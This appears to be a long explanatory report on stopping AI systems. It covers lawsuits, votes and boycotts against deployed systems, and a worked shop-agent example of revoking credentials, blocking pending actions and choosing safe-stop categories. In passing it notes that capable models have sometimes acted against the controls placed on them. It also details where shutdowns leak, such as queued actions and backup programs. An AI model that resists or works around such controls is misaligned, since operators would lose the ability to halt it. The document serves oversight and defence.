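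A temporary veto would meet some of these objections. A set number of researchers could pause a system for, say, two weeks, during which the safety committee would have to publish its reasons for resuming or stopping. Managers could not ignore the researchers, who still could not end a project alone. The company would also need to protect the pay and careers of researchers who used the veto, because Uber's Miller had been free to send a warning and it made no difference.

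## The public: lawsuits, votes, local decisions and boycotts

People outside a company can't use its internal channels to stop an AI system, but they can sue, vote, put pressure on officials, stop using a product or refuse to work with it. How widely the system is halted depends on whether a judge, a council or the company itself gives the order.

| Route | Who can use it | How long it takes | What it can reach |
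|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | People the system harms or is likely to harm, and in some countries unions, charities or public defenders | Days or weeks for an interim order, often years for a judgment | The defendant's use of the system, or the law that authorises it |
| Ballot or petition | Voters in the town or state | Often three to six months once officials agree to a vote | What that town or state runs or allows |
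| Pressure on officials | Anyone | One meeting if most members agree, otherwise months of campaigning | Public contracts and permits |
| Protest | Anyone | Days to years | Any decision that the target can reverse |
| Boycott | Customers and users | Days to attract attention, with no certain result | A company's income and reputation |
| Strike | Workers, usually through a union | Days to months | The employers that sign the resulting agreement |

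### What a claimant has to show

A system may keep running for years during a lawsuit, so claimants often first ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the judge decides the case.

The American test comes from *Winter*, a 2008 Supreme Court case in which environmental groups sought to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. To get an order, claimants must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money can't make up for it later. Perez notes that the Court described a test requiring only a "possibility" of such harm as "too lenient".

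Many harms from AI fit this test badly. A job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects loses wages, which a court can award her later, so she may fail to get a preliminary injunction even if her case is strong. She may also never learn that software rejected her. People whose faces a camera scans every day can argue more easily that money won't repair the harm, but they still have to find time and a lawyer, and point to a law that the scanning probably breaks. Perez gives courts' dependence on claimants as one reason they deal badly with small, scattered harms.

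### Robodebt

From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It used a fixed calculation rather than a trained model, but the effort to stop it is one of the best-documented attempts by the public to stop a government from automating decisions about them.

The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The scheme treated her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise.

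The scheme was hard to stop with a single lawsuit because the government could cancel the claimant's debt. In 2019 it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, got further. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and days later it conceded in court that her debt had no legal basis. By then it had wrongly pursued about 433,000 people for some A$1.76 billion. A class action won A$112 million in compensation after the averaging had ended.

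*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes the many kinds of pressure it took to expose the scheme. People complained to the department and campaigned on social media, a whistle-blower went to the press, and the ombudsman and several Senate committees investigated. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. The lawsuits mattered because they forced the government to defend the calculation before a judge, which it could not do. The scheme still ran for more than three years.

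### SyRI and the São Paulo metro

Dutch campaigners challenged the law behind SyRI ("system risk indication"), which linked government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials devised the system in 2014 and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The claimants in the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) were four civil-society organisations, a national council for welfare clients and two individuals. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest, so the campaigners did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly accused.

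The court ruled on 5 February 2020, about two years after the case began, that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had disclosed too little about how SyRI worked for anyone to check its results. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, describes the ruling as an order to stop using SyRI, while Dommering (2020), in a Dutch case note, calls it a declaration that the law was not binding. The difference mattered little in practice because the authorities needed that law to link the records. The government did not appeal.

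A ruling like this one, which removed SyRI's legal basis across the Netherlands, reaches further than an injunction against one user. But a parliament can pass a new law, as the Dutch parliament did in 2024 with an act on data sharing between agencies that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

In Brazil, public defenders and three civil-society groups sued the company that runs most of the São Paulo metro, which carried nearly 5 million passengers a day (Global Voices, *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use*, 2022). On 22 March 2022 a judge barred the company from using facial recognition on passengers. She weighed their fundamental rights against the large sum the metro had already spent, so she let the company keep installing the equipment, which was not yet in operation (Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo, 2022).

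The order lasted about six months. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa*, report that an appeal court revoked it because the claimants had not shown urgency or a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. The metro could then install and run the system. The AI Incident Database still lists the programme as suspended, and Perez's 41 court-ordered stops include it. At least one of those stops was therefore a temporary ban on a programme that had not started.

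An interim order worked better in another São Paulo case. In 2018 a consumer group, Idec, sued ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4, over cameras that analysed passengers' faces on its platforms. The judge ordered the company to stop and to guarantee compliance by putting stickers over the cameras, which let any passenger see whether it had obeyed (Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo, 2021). Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) reports that the court awarded R$100,000 in collective damages in May 2021 and that both sides appealed.

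### Changes that came before a ruling

Some companies change a system while the case is still going on. Deliveroo, the food delivery company, used to rank its Italian riders by how reliably they turned up for shifts and how often they worked at busy times, and higher-ranked riders chose their shifts first. Riders were marked down for missing a booked shift whatever the reason, including illness or a strike.

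Three unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's ranking of riders was discriminatory. It ordered the company to pay €50,000 and publicise the decision. Deliveroo had dropped the booking system about two months earlier, so the ruling did not halt it. The ruling mainly helped other workers, because it established that a company can discriminate by ignoring why workers are absent.

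Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, also restricted its service after lawsuits, without a court order. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families followed. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

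It is hard to say how much the families' lawsuits contributed to the age limit. Character.AI cited press reports and questions from regulators, and a day earlier two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. But reporters and senators got much of their evidence from long extracts of the chats that the families had made public in their court filings. The company settled with several families in January 2026. The settlements did not resolve whether the law required an age limit, so a competitor could choose not to adopt one.

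### City bans on facial recognition

In 2019 San Francisco became the first big American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. More than a dozen cities followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. Unlike cancelling one supplier's contract, a ban like this covers every supplier.

A city's ban on facial recognition covers only the city's own staff. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Cities can also loosen their bans. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, but after a rise in violent crime it changed the rules in July 2022 to let police use the technology to investigate serious offences.

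### Towns that cancelled plate readers

The largest local opposition so far has been to Flock Safety's cameras, which read licence plates and use AI to recognise cars by make, colour or stickers. Police in one town can often search another town's records, so residents worry about how officers elsewhere may use them.

Counts of the cancellations vary. In February 2026 an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) found at least 30 places that had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled contracts since the start of 2025. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that opposes police use of plate readers without a warrant, listed 284 local governments by 22 October. Its list leaves out pauses and changes of supplier, but includes a few places that cancelled before any cameras were working. Much of the growth came in August, when Secure Justice, another campaign group, recorded 90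 cancellations, four times July's number, according to TechSpot.

Both groups would like the number to be high, but the Institute for Justice gives a date and a stated reason for each case, so anyone can check it. Even 284 is a small minority of the more than 5,000 communities Flock says it works with.

Some local governments gave reasons other than public anger for cancelling. Hewitt, Texas, had lost its state funding. A county in Missouri cancelled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, called the tool "less useful" because other local governments had dropped it. This may help explain why cancellations sped up, since each departure makes a shared network less valuable to the remaining members.

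League City, near Houston, let its residents decide whether to keep its Flock cameras. In August 2026 the council voted 7–0 to put the cameras on the November ballot as a non-binding question. In October it passed a resolution committing the city to disable them within 72 hours if voters said no (Houston Public Media's *League City to disable Flock cameras if voters reject them in November* (2026)). On 3 November, 54% of the roughly 46,400 people who voted on the question rejected them, and two days later staff began putting bags over the 55 cameras (Infobae's *Los votantes de una ciudad de Texas ordenaron apagar las cámaras* (2026)).

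The council's October promise mattered more than the wording of the ballot, because without it the city could have kept the cameras despite the vote. The vote's reach was still limited, because police could also use 29 cameras owned by homeowners' associations and businesses, according to Fox 26 Houston's *League City Flock camera vote*. The resolution directed the associations to remove any on city land.

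Residents also gave up a system that police said had aided 305 investigations in a year, including murder cases. PJ Media's *Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers, but the Mayor Wanted Them Covered* (2026) points out that "aided" could mean anything from supplying a lead to finding a suspect. Voters needed to know how many of those cases would have failed without the cameras, but nobody has published that figure.

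Elsewhere residents have forced a vote themselves. In Conroe, also in Texas, campaigners for a ban on Flock license plate cameras needed 1,031 valid signatures. They submitted about 2,174, of which the city verified 1,251. The council then had to adopt the ban or hold an election, and chose an election on 1 May 2027, as Fox 26 Houston's *Conroe voters to decide fate of Flock license plate cameras* (2026) reports. The cameras can keep running until then. The ban would also cover Flock's competitors, so the city couldn't sign with another company instead. Voters in York, Maine, approved a ban in November that took effect at once. It also requires a public vote before the town buys other surveillance technology.

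A town can also restrict its use of the cameras without ending it. Cleveland extended its contract but restricted searches linked to immigration and cut off a regional intelligence centre, according to Infobae. Los Angeles police said in July that they would not renew their contract, after an audit found that in two months officers had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. In September they were still negotiating with the company (The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026)), so the case is a dispute rather than a cancellation.

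A vote to cancel can be hard to carry out because Flock owns the cameras. After Plymouth, Minnesota, cancelled in September, its police chief waited more than a week for a proper reply from the company, then had staff unplug the cameras. In nearby Dayton, Flock put a camera back into service after the city had told it not to, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (2026).

### Robotaxis in New York and Wuhan

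An AI system is easier to stop when it still needs permission to operate. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions objected, and she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. The opponents only needed lawmakers not to act, while campaigners against plate readers had to persuade councils to give up something the police already used.

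In China, residents of Wuhan protested in 2024 against Baidu's robotaxis, which they feared would put taxi drivers out of work. Regulators froze new permits late that year "to calm public sentiment" and started issuing them again in early 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators froze permits again after Baidu's 2026 outage, but in the first case they were responding to a fear about jobs, which a software update could not fix. The protesters won a delay of several months, but Baidu kept its service in Wuhan and was running hundreds of cars across China by 2026.

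### England's exam grades

The fastest reversal came from a protest. The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and on how teachers had ranked their pupils. When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools.

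Students demonstrated outside the education ministry, and some prepared legal challenges. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and gave each student the higher of their teachers' grade and the algorithm's.

Several things made this easier than stopping robodebt. Hundreds of thousands of people got their results on the same morning and could compare grades with their friends, whereas robodebt letters reached people separately and many recipients assumed the mistake was their own. The people with lowered grades were about to lose university places, so the press could show the harm immediately. One minister could reverse the decision, a substitute set of grades already existed, and Scotland had made the same change a week before.

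After the reversal, the share of A-levels given one of the two top grades was 38%, up from about 25% in 2019, and universities had to find room for students they had turned away. Teachers' grades may have been fairer to individuals, but they were more generous than exam grades would have been.

### When boycotts work

The best-documented boycott of an AI product began in late January 2026, when young activists started a campaign called QuitGPT over political donations by OpenAI's president. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up on its website, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions*. The campaign grew after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

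The organisers soon claimed 2.5 million participants. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) notes that this figure included people who had only shared news of the boycott, and that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its weekly users.

App data show a sharper but briefer reaction. People removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often as usual on the day after the deal, and American downloads of Claude rose 51% in a day (Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI*). These figures are changes in daily rates, so they don't measure how many people left for good.

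Sam Altman wrote that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI announced additional wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract. Employees and the press were also criticising OpenAI at the time, so the boycott can be only part of the reason the terms changed.

This fits the sociologist Brayden King's 2008 study of boycotts against large American companies. He found that companies were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily and when their reputation or sales were already declining. Publicity mattered more than lost sales. The boycott of OpenAI got publicity, but the company's business was growing.

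A company may give in to public pressure more easily when it can drop something minor. In February 2026, a Super Bowl advert by Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, showed cameras helping to find lost dogs, and many viewers disliked the idea of a neighbourhood network that could search for anyone. Ring kept its own product but ended its partnership with Flock, a license-plate reader company, because the partnership was easier to abandon. Flock had nothing to do with the advert, but cities including Boston and Santa Clara also suspended or ended their contracts with it (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*).

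### Strikes and traffic cones

Workers can do more than customers because their employer usually can't replace them all at once. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees. Actors struck for 118 days the same year and won the right to consent to, and be paid for, digital copies of themselves.

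The union can take a studio that breaks these restrictions to arbitration. The restrictions cover only the companies that signed and last only as long as the contract. The writers' agreement ran for three years, so the union had to bargain over AI again in 2026. A strike also works only if the system has not yet replaced the workers. If studios had already been able to produce scripts without writers, a walkout would have put little pressure on them.

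Some people stop AI systems directly. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that a driverless car would stop if they put a traffic cone on its bonnet. Anyone could do this without a court ruling or a vote, and it drew attention to the cars, but it also blocked traffic. It did not stop the state's utilities commission from allowing Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid service in the city that August.

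### Complaints that oblige nobody to act

Most people will never sue or organise a petition, but they might file a complaint. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its monitoring work, but the Act does not give the person a right to a decision or set a deadline for an answer.

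European privacy law gives complainants stronger rights. A data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate, and the complainant can go to court if the authority does nothing or gives no update within three months. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a penalty or an order. The AI Act's complaints procedure is weak. The Act partly makes up for this by letting approved consumer organisations seek injunctions, but someone still has to persuade one to take the case.

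Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, people can demand that a website remove an intimate image of them, real or AI-generated, that was published without their consent. The platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request, with no court involved. Congress could make this duty automatic because the question is narrow. Establishing whether a hiring tool is unfair takes far longer, and an automatic right to shut one down on request would invite abuse by competitors. A duty to investigate and give reasons within, say, 60 days would be easier to justify.

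### Should the public have stronger rights to object?

Cohen and Suzor argue that people need ways to challenge AI collectively as well as through individual complaints. Companies often say that their products serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that is. When a company consults the public, it usually chooses who takes part and which questions are open. Anthropic, for example, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. This kind of consultation can show what most participants want, but it is less likely to reveal harm to a small group, because most participants will never have experienced it.

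They suggest opening audits to outsiders and letting public interest groups help make and enforce rules. They also suggest letting those groups sue to enforce a government's contract for AI. A privacy group could then have sued over Flock's cameras in Evanston without waiting for the city to do so. They note that ordinary class actions often fail because claimants must prove a recognised legal wrong and an individual injury, and because the likely damages are too small to attract lawyers.

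The objection to such rights is that the people who use them may not represent everyone else. Suppose robotaxis would cost 1,000 taxi drivers $20,000 a year each and save a million passengers $30 a year each. Passengers would gain $30 million a year and drivers would lose $20 million. But many drivers would go to council meetings to protect $20,000, while few passengers would go to save $30. If the council listens to whoever turns up, it will keep the robotaxis out, even though the passengers' gains could in principle compensate every driver with $10 million left over.

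The same reasoning also explains why harmful systems survive. A company that earns millions from a biased screening tool will hire lobbyists, while each rejected applicant loses too little, or knows too little, to fight the tool. Without rights for groups, the company may be the best-organised minority. Similarly, Cohen and Suzor found that the same well-connected participants tended to dominate online consultations in Madrid and Taiwan. Rules that ignore organised groups do not keep them out, and make it harder to see who is influencing the result.

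The danger is greater when a group can block a system alone than when it can only force others to decide. Conroe's 1,031 signatures only require the council to adopt the ban or put it to all the voters, including those who think the cameras catch criminals. In League City, 46% of voters wanted to keep the cameras, after a year in which councils across the country had heard mostly from opponents. That result suggests why the further step of a council decision or public vote is worth the wait.

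## Carrying out a stop: what is switched off and what keeps running

After a council votes to stop a system or a regulator orders it, someone still has to switch it off. An agent can have several parts to switch off, because the model only produces text and a separate program turns that text into actions by using accounts and other software. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so its operator can stop it by ordinary means, such as closing an account, whatever the model produces.

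Suppose a shop uses an agent to reorder stock. One morning the agent starts ordering ten times as much as the shop needs, and at 10:40 the manager decides to stop it. The agent has placed ten orders since nine o'clock, one every ten minutes. The shop's ordering software holds each order for half an hour before sending it, so three are still waiting and seven have gone to suppliers. Five of those are firm purchases, and two are reservations that the supplier will turn into purchases at noon unless the shop cancels them. A timer will start the agent again at six o'clock to restock for the evening.

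### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent. The table applies them to the shop, assuming that the agent's program runs on a rented cloud server and that the model belongs to an AI company.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | New instructions from the model | The program, the instructions it already has and the three waiting orders |
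| Access to tools | The shop | New orders through the account the shop closes | Orders through any other account the agent can use, and perhaps the waiting orders |
| The program's server | The shop or its cloud company | The program, until someone or something restarts it elsewhere | The waiting orders |
| The model's servers | The model's provider | Answers to every customer that relies on those servers | The program and the waiting orders |
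| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator, in principle | Whatever runs on them | The waiting orders, which are on other machines |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Every machine on that supply | The waiting orders, if their machine has power |

None of these cuts recalls the seven orders already sent to suppliers. The two reservations will still become purchases at noon, because the supplier's computers will convert them without another message from the agent.

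The shop can switch off only the tools and the program's server. Closing the agent's access to tools is usually the better choice, because it prevents an order even after the agent has decided to place one, and it doesn't affect the model's other customers. Stopping the processors is mostly a theoretical option. Export controls govern who may buy advanced chips, not what the chips do afterwards. Researchers have proposed processors that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation, so that a regulator could stop them by letting it lapse. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers a deployed system runs on, the processors or the power supply.

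### Why a cancel button is not enough

Many agents have a cancel button, but pressing it may not stop an action already under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions in six widely used frameworks for building agents. In every framework, at least one kind of action still took effect after Khan cancelled the run.

Five of the six frameworks let a person approve an action before it happens. In all five, the pause held back the action that needed approval but not other actions the agent had started in the same step. A manager who refused one suspicious order might find that a second had already gone out. The fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs when real models ran on the software in tasks designed to expose it. In more natural test tasks, the models took actions one at a time, so the fault did not show up.

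Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case much like the shop's. An operator receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the agent's key and sees its program close, but a message already queued elsewhere can still turn a reservation into a purchase. In three of their test runs, which only cancelled the task or only retired its permission, an action that was already scheduled still went through. The action was refused in the runs that also placed a block at the receiving end. The tests were small and involved no outside companies, but they support putting the block where an action takes effect.

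Khan's remedy works similarly. Every action has to pass through a gate outside the agent's software. The gate stopped all the faults Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each action. It fails if an action can reach the outside world by another route.

Capable models have sometimes acted against the controls placed on them, so a stop should not depend on the system's cooperation. A block in the shop's ordering software meets that requirement if the agent cannot change it.

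### The order of shutdown

The manager can work out what to do first by asking which delay would cost most.

1. Revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts. The agent is due to place another order at 10:50, so this cannot wait. The revocation should also cover any sub-agents, which are agents it has passed work to, because *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that stopping an agent may mean intervening on each of them. Some services check only whether a key has expired. If the key lasts an hour, the agent could place six more orders, worth $2,400 at an average of $400 each. If it lasts five minutes, the agent could place one at most.

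2. Block new actions where they take effect. The ordering software should refuse anything in the agent's name, including orders it accepted before the revocation, and the manager should turn off the six o'clock timer.

3. Deal with the pending actions. Without a block, the three waiting orders would go out at 10:50, 11:00 and 11:10. A member of staff, using a separate account, cancels or corrects them, then cancels the two reservations before noon. The five firm purchases depend on the suppliers' goodwill or the contract. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends agreeing cancellation periods for high-value commitments in advance, and requiring a person's approval before an agent makes an irreversible one.

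4. Save the logs before anyone wipes or shuts down the server, since a sudden loss of power can corrupt them. The shop should also copy the records kept by its ordering software and its suppliers. An executive of the security company Mitiga, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, advises companies to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence.

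5. Tell those affected. Suppliers need to know which orders are mistakes, and staff need to know that they must now order by hand. A supplier that is already loading a lorry should get a call much sooner than this.

6. Confirm the stop. Somebody who did not carry out the shutdown should check for running programs, pending tasks and accounts that still work.

Telling people what is happening also prevents new harm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but they saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

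Confirmation can take longer than the rest of the shutdown. Zhu and Wang allow three results: the old permission can cause no further actions, it still can, or the evidence is too weak to tell. In their scheme, the third does not become the first just because time has passed. So if a supplier does not answer the telephone, the manager does not yet know whether the noon purchases will go ahead. The manager may also need to check more than one machine. Participants in a US government workshop warned that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

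Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent can set off other work. If the shop had a backup program that took over whenever the agent stopped responding, revoking the agent's credentials would start the backup, which might place orders using the same wrong figures. The manager would need to disable the backup first. Lu is writing about agents under test, but an agent in service can have the same kind of backup.

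Revoking the credentials also leaves the agent registered with services that trust it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes ending an agent's current session from deleting its identity and notifying every connected service. The shop should delete the identity if it does not plan to use the agent again.

### Safe states

Perez notes that the EU's AI Act does not define the safe state in which high-risk systems must be able to halt. Engineers have had to be more precise about industrial machinery. The standard IEC 60204-1 sets out three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes them under the standard's European name. The table's last column applies them to the shop.

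| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately and stops without control | The shop revokes all access at once |
| 1 | It brakes under power, then loses power | Work in progress is finished or cancelled, then access ends |
| 2 | It brakes under power and stays powered | The agent pauses and keeps its access |

The sensor manufacturer wenglor says in *Stop Category* that categories 0 and 1 may be used in an emergency but category 2 may not. A machine stopped under category 2 still has power and could start moving again. A category 1 stop can be quick. In an ABB robot manual, *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a controller that uses the robot's motors to brake it and cuts their power after about one second.

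The shop faces a difficulty that a robot's operator does not, because an orderly wind-down is better for the suppliers but an agent that orders ten times too much should not be in charge of it. The shop can solve this by cutting off the agent at once, as in category 0, while staff with their own account deal with the unfinished orders, as in category 1.

An abrupt stop can be dangerous. A driverless car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a fleet that stalls, as Baidu's did in Wuhan, can block a city's roads. Pulling over is usually safer, but not when a person is under the car, as in the Cruise accident. The safe way to stop a car therefore depends on where it is and what has just happened. When the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

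In a hospital, the choice between an immediate stop and a gradual one depends on how fast the fault does harm. Suppose software moves urgent scans to the top of a queue, and staff discover that it misplaces one urgent scan an hour. Forty scans are waiting, four of them urgent, and staff need half an hour to sort the queue by hand. If they cut off the software immediately, all four urgent scans could stay hidden while they sort. The software would misplace only half an urgent scan on average in that half-hour, so a gradual handover is safer. If it misplaced ten an hour, it would misplace five during the handover, and the hospital should cut it off immediately.

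A system also has to stay safe after it is halted. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The shop has a much milder version of this problem. Its reservations become purchases unless someone cancels them, so switching off the agent at 10:40 isn't enough to make the shop safe.

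### Stopping only part of a system

Suppose the shop has two branches, and the agent also answers customers' emails. If the agent uses one account for everything, closing that account stops the emails and the orders for both branches. If it has a separate credential for each branch and each job, the manager can stop only the orders at the branch with the fault.

An operator can stop a system for particular users, places or functions only if it has prepared to do so. To stop it for some users, the operator must know who they are, as the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos showed. To stop it in one place, the operator must know where each part is acting, as Waymo does with its cars. To stop one function, the operator must have given each function its own permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a register that gives each agent its own identity and owner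 and lists the users, settings and tools it is allowed. It also recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, since the register would otherwise understate what the agent can do.

Good records matter as much as separate credentials. Lu notes that shutting down an agent may interrupt unrelated work if the records of its tasks are incomplete. If two departments share an agent and one's permission ends, deleting the agent would also stop the other's work. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue only after it switched to the permission that was still valid.

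*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of broad and narrow stops. The experiment used a smart-home service in which an assistant answered questions and switched a lamp, while an independent program controlled two other devices. The assistant then read a faulty schedule, and the alarm came 15 seconds after it started work. The figures are averages per run.

| What the operator stopped | Faulty lamp commands that got through | Healthy commands from the independent program |
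|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| Only the source of the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Every command to any device | 0 | 0 |
| Only the work that the faulty schedule had reached | 0 | 10 |

Stopping the source had no effect because the assistant had already read the schedule. The last option worked because the system recorded which agent had read what. In the shop, the wrong order quantities might come from a faulty sales forecast that another program also uses to set prices. Stopping only the ordering agent would leave the wrong prices in place.

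Narrow stops have drawbacks too. The most selective setting that Zhan and colleagues tried withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp, so the assistant kept giving faulty answers, about 33 per run. In the slowest 1% of cases, stop commands could take up to about 2.3 seconds to reach the busiest site, which is too long if the next action is a second away. Their software therefore starts with a broader block and lifts the unnecessary parts once the stop is confirmed. The shop could do the same by stopping all ordering first and reopening the second branch after checking its orders.

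### Drills and manual fallbacks

A stop may not work if nobody has tested it. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they recommend drills and mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent, and can also apply to companies that deploy agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should also have shutdown policies for when monitoring fails.

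Drills can test people or technical controls. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong. This can show whether people know who is in charge, but not whether a revoked key stops working. The shop could test that by putting a harmless order in the queue, revoking the agent's credentials and timing how long the software takes to refuse the order. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, so the length of this delay matters.

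Operators may also be able to roll back to an earlier version, and should know in advance how long a rollback takes, as Microsoft's standard requires. The AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill, would have the Homeland Security Secretary consider requiring, among other measures, a move to an earlier version or a backup system. A rollback helps only if the fault is in the new version. If a wrong sales forecast caused the shop's huge orders, the old version would place them too.

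The operator then has to manage without the system. In 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. They also suggested spreading work across several AI providers. Using several providers protects against an outage at one of them, but not against a fault in the operator's own data or program.

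Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough, for example, to triage patients or authorise payments. Existing continuity rules do not require these organisations to be able to work without AI. For equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, Perez proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password.

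Manual fallbacks also become less reliable when nobody uses them. After two years of automatic ordering, the employees who knew each supplier's minimum quantities and delivery days may have left. The shop could keep a printed list of suppliers and have staff place one supplier's orders by hand each month. This would take a few hours a month, and staff would find out whether the list was out of date before they needed it.

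## Setting the scope, and deciding when a system may return

Before restarting a system, its operator has to settle what the system may do. The system may face limits from a client, an insurer, the board and the law, each set for different reasons, and it has to meet all of them. The strictest limit on each part of the scope is therefore the binding one.

### A refund agent and its limits

Suppose a customer-service company runs an agent that pays refunds for an online shop. The agent pays 40,000 refunds a year, and 2% of them, or 800, are wrong. The customer-service company bears the cost of the mistakes.

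The shop, the company's client, allows refunds of up to $500 and requires the company to insure every one. The insurer covers refunds only up to $250 because it cannot yet price larger mistakes. The company's board accepts losses of up to $150,000 a year from wrong refunds, before any insurance payment. A consumer protection rule requires a person to review every refusal. The table lists other, simpler limits.

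| Part of the scope | What each party demands | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Client: refunds and exchanges. Insurer: refunds only | Refunds only |
| Place | Client: United States and Canada. Insurer: United States | United States |
| Users | Client: all customers. Company's fraud team: accounts over 30 days old | Accounts over 30 days old |
| Volume | Client: 60,000 refunds a year. Company: as many as its staff can support | 40,000 a year |
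| Value | Client: $500 a refund. Insurer: $250. Board: $150,000 of losses a year | $250 a refund |
| Human approval | Client: none. Consumer rule: a person reviews refusals | A person reviews refusals |

The board's limit is a yearly total, so the company has to convert it into a cap on each refund. The yearly loss is the number of refunds times the error rate times the average wrong refund. With a cap of $250, the average wrong refund is $150, and the loss is 40,000 × 0.02 × $150, or $120,000. With a cap of $500, the average rises to $260 and the loss to $208,000.

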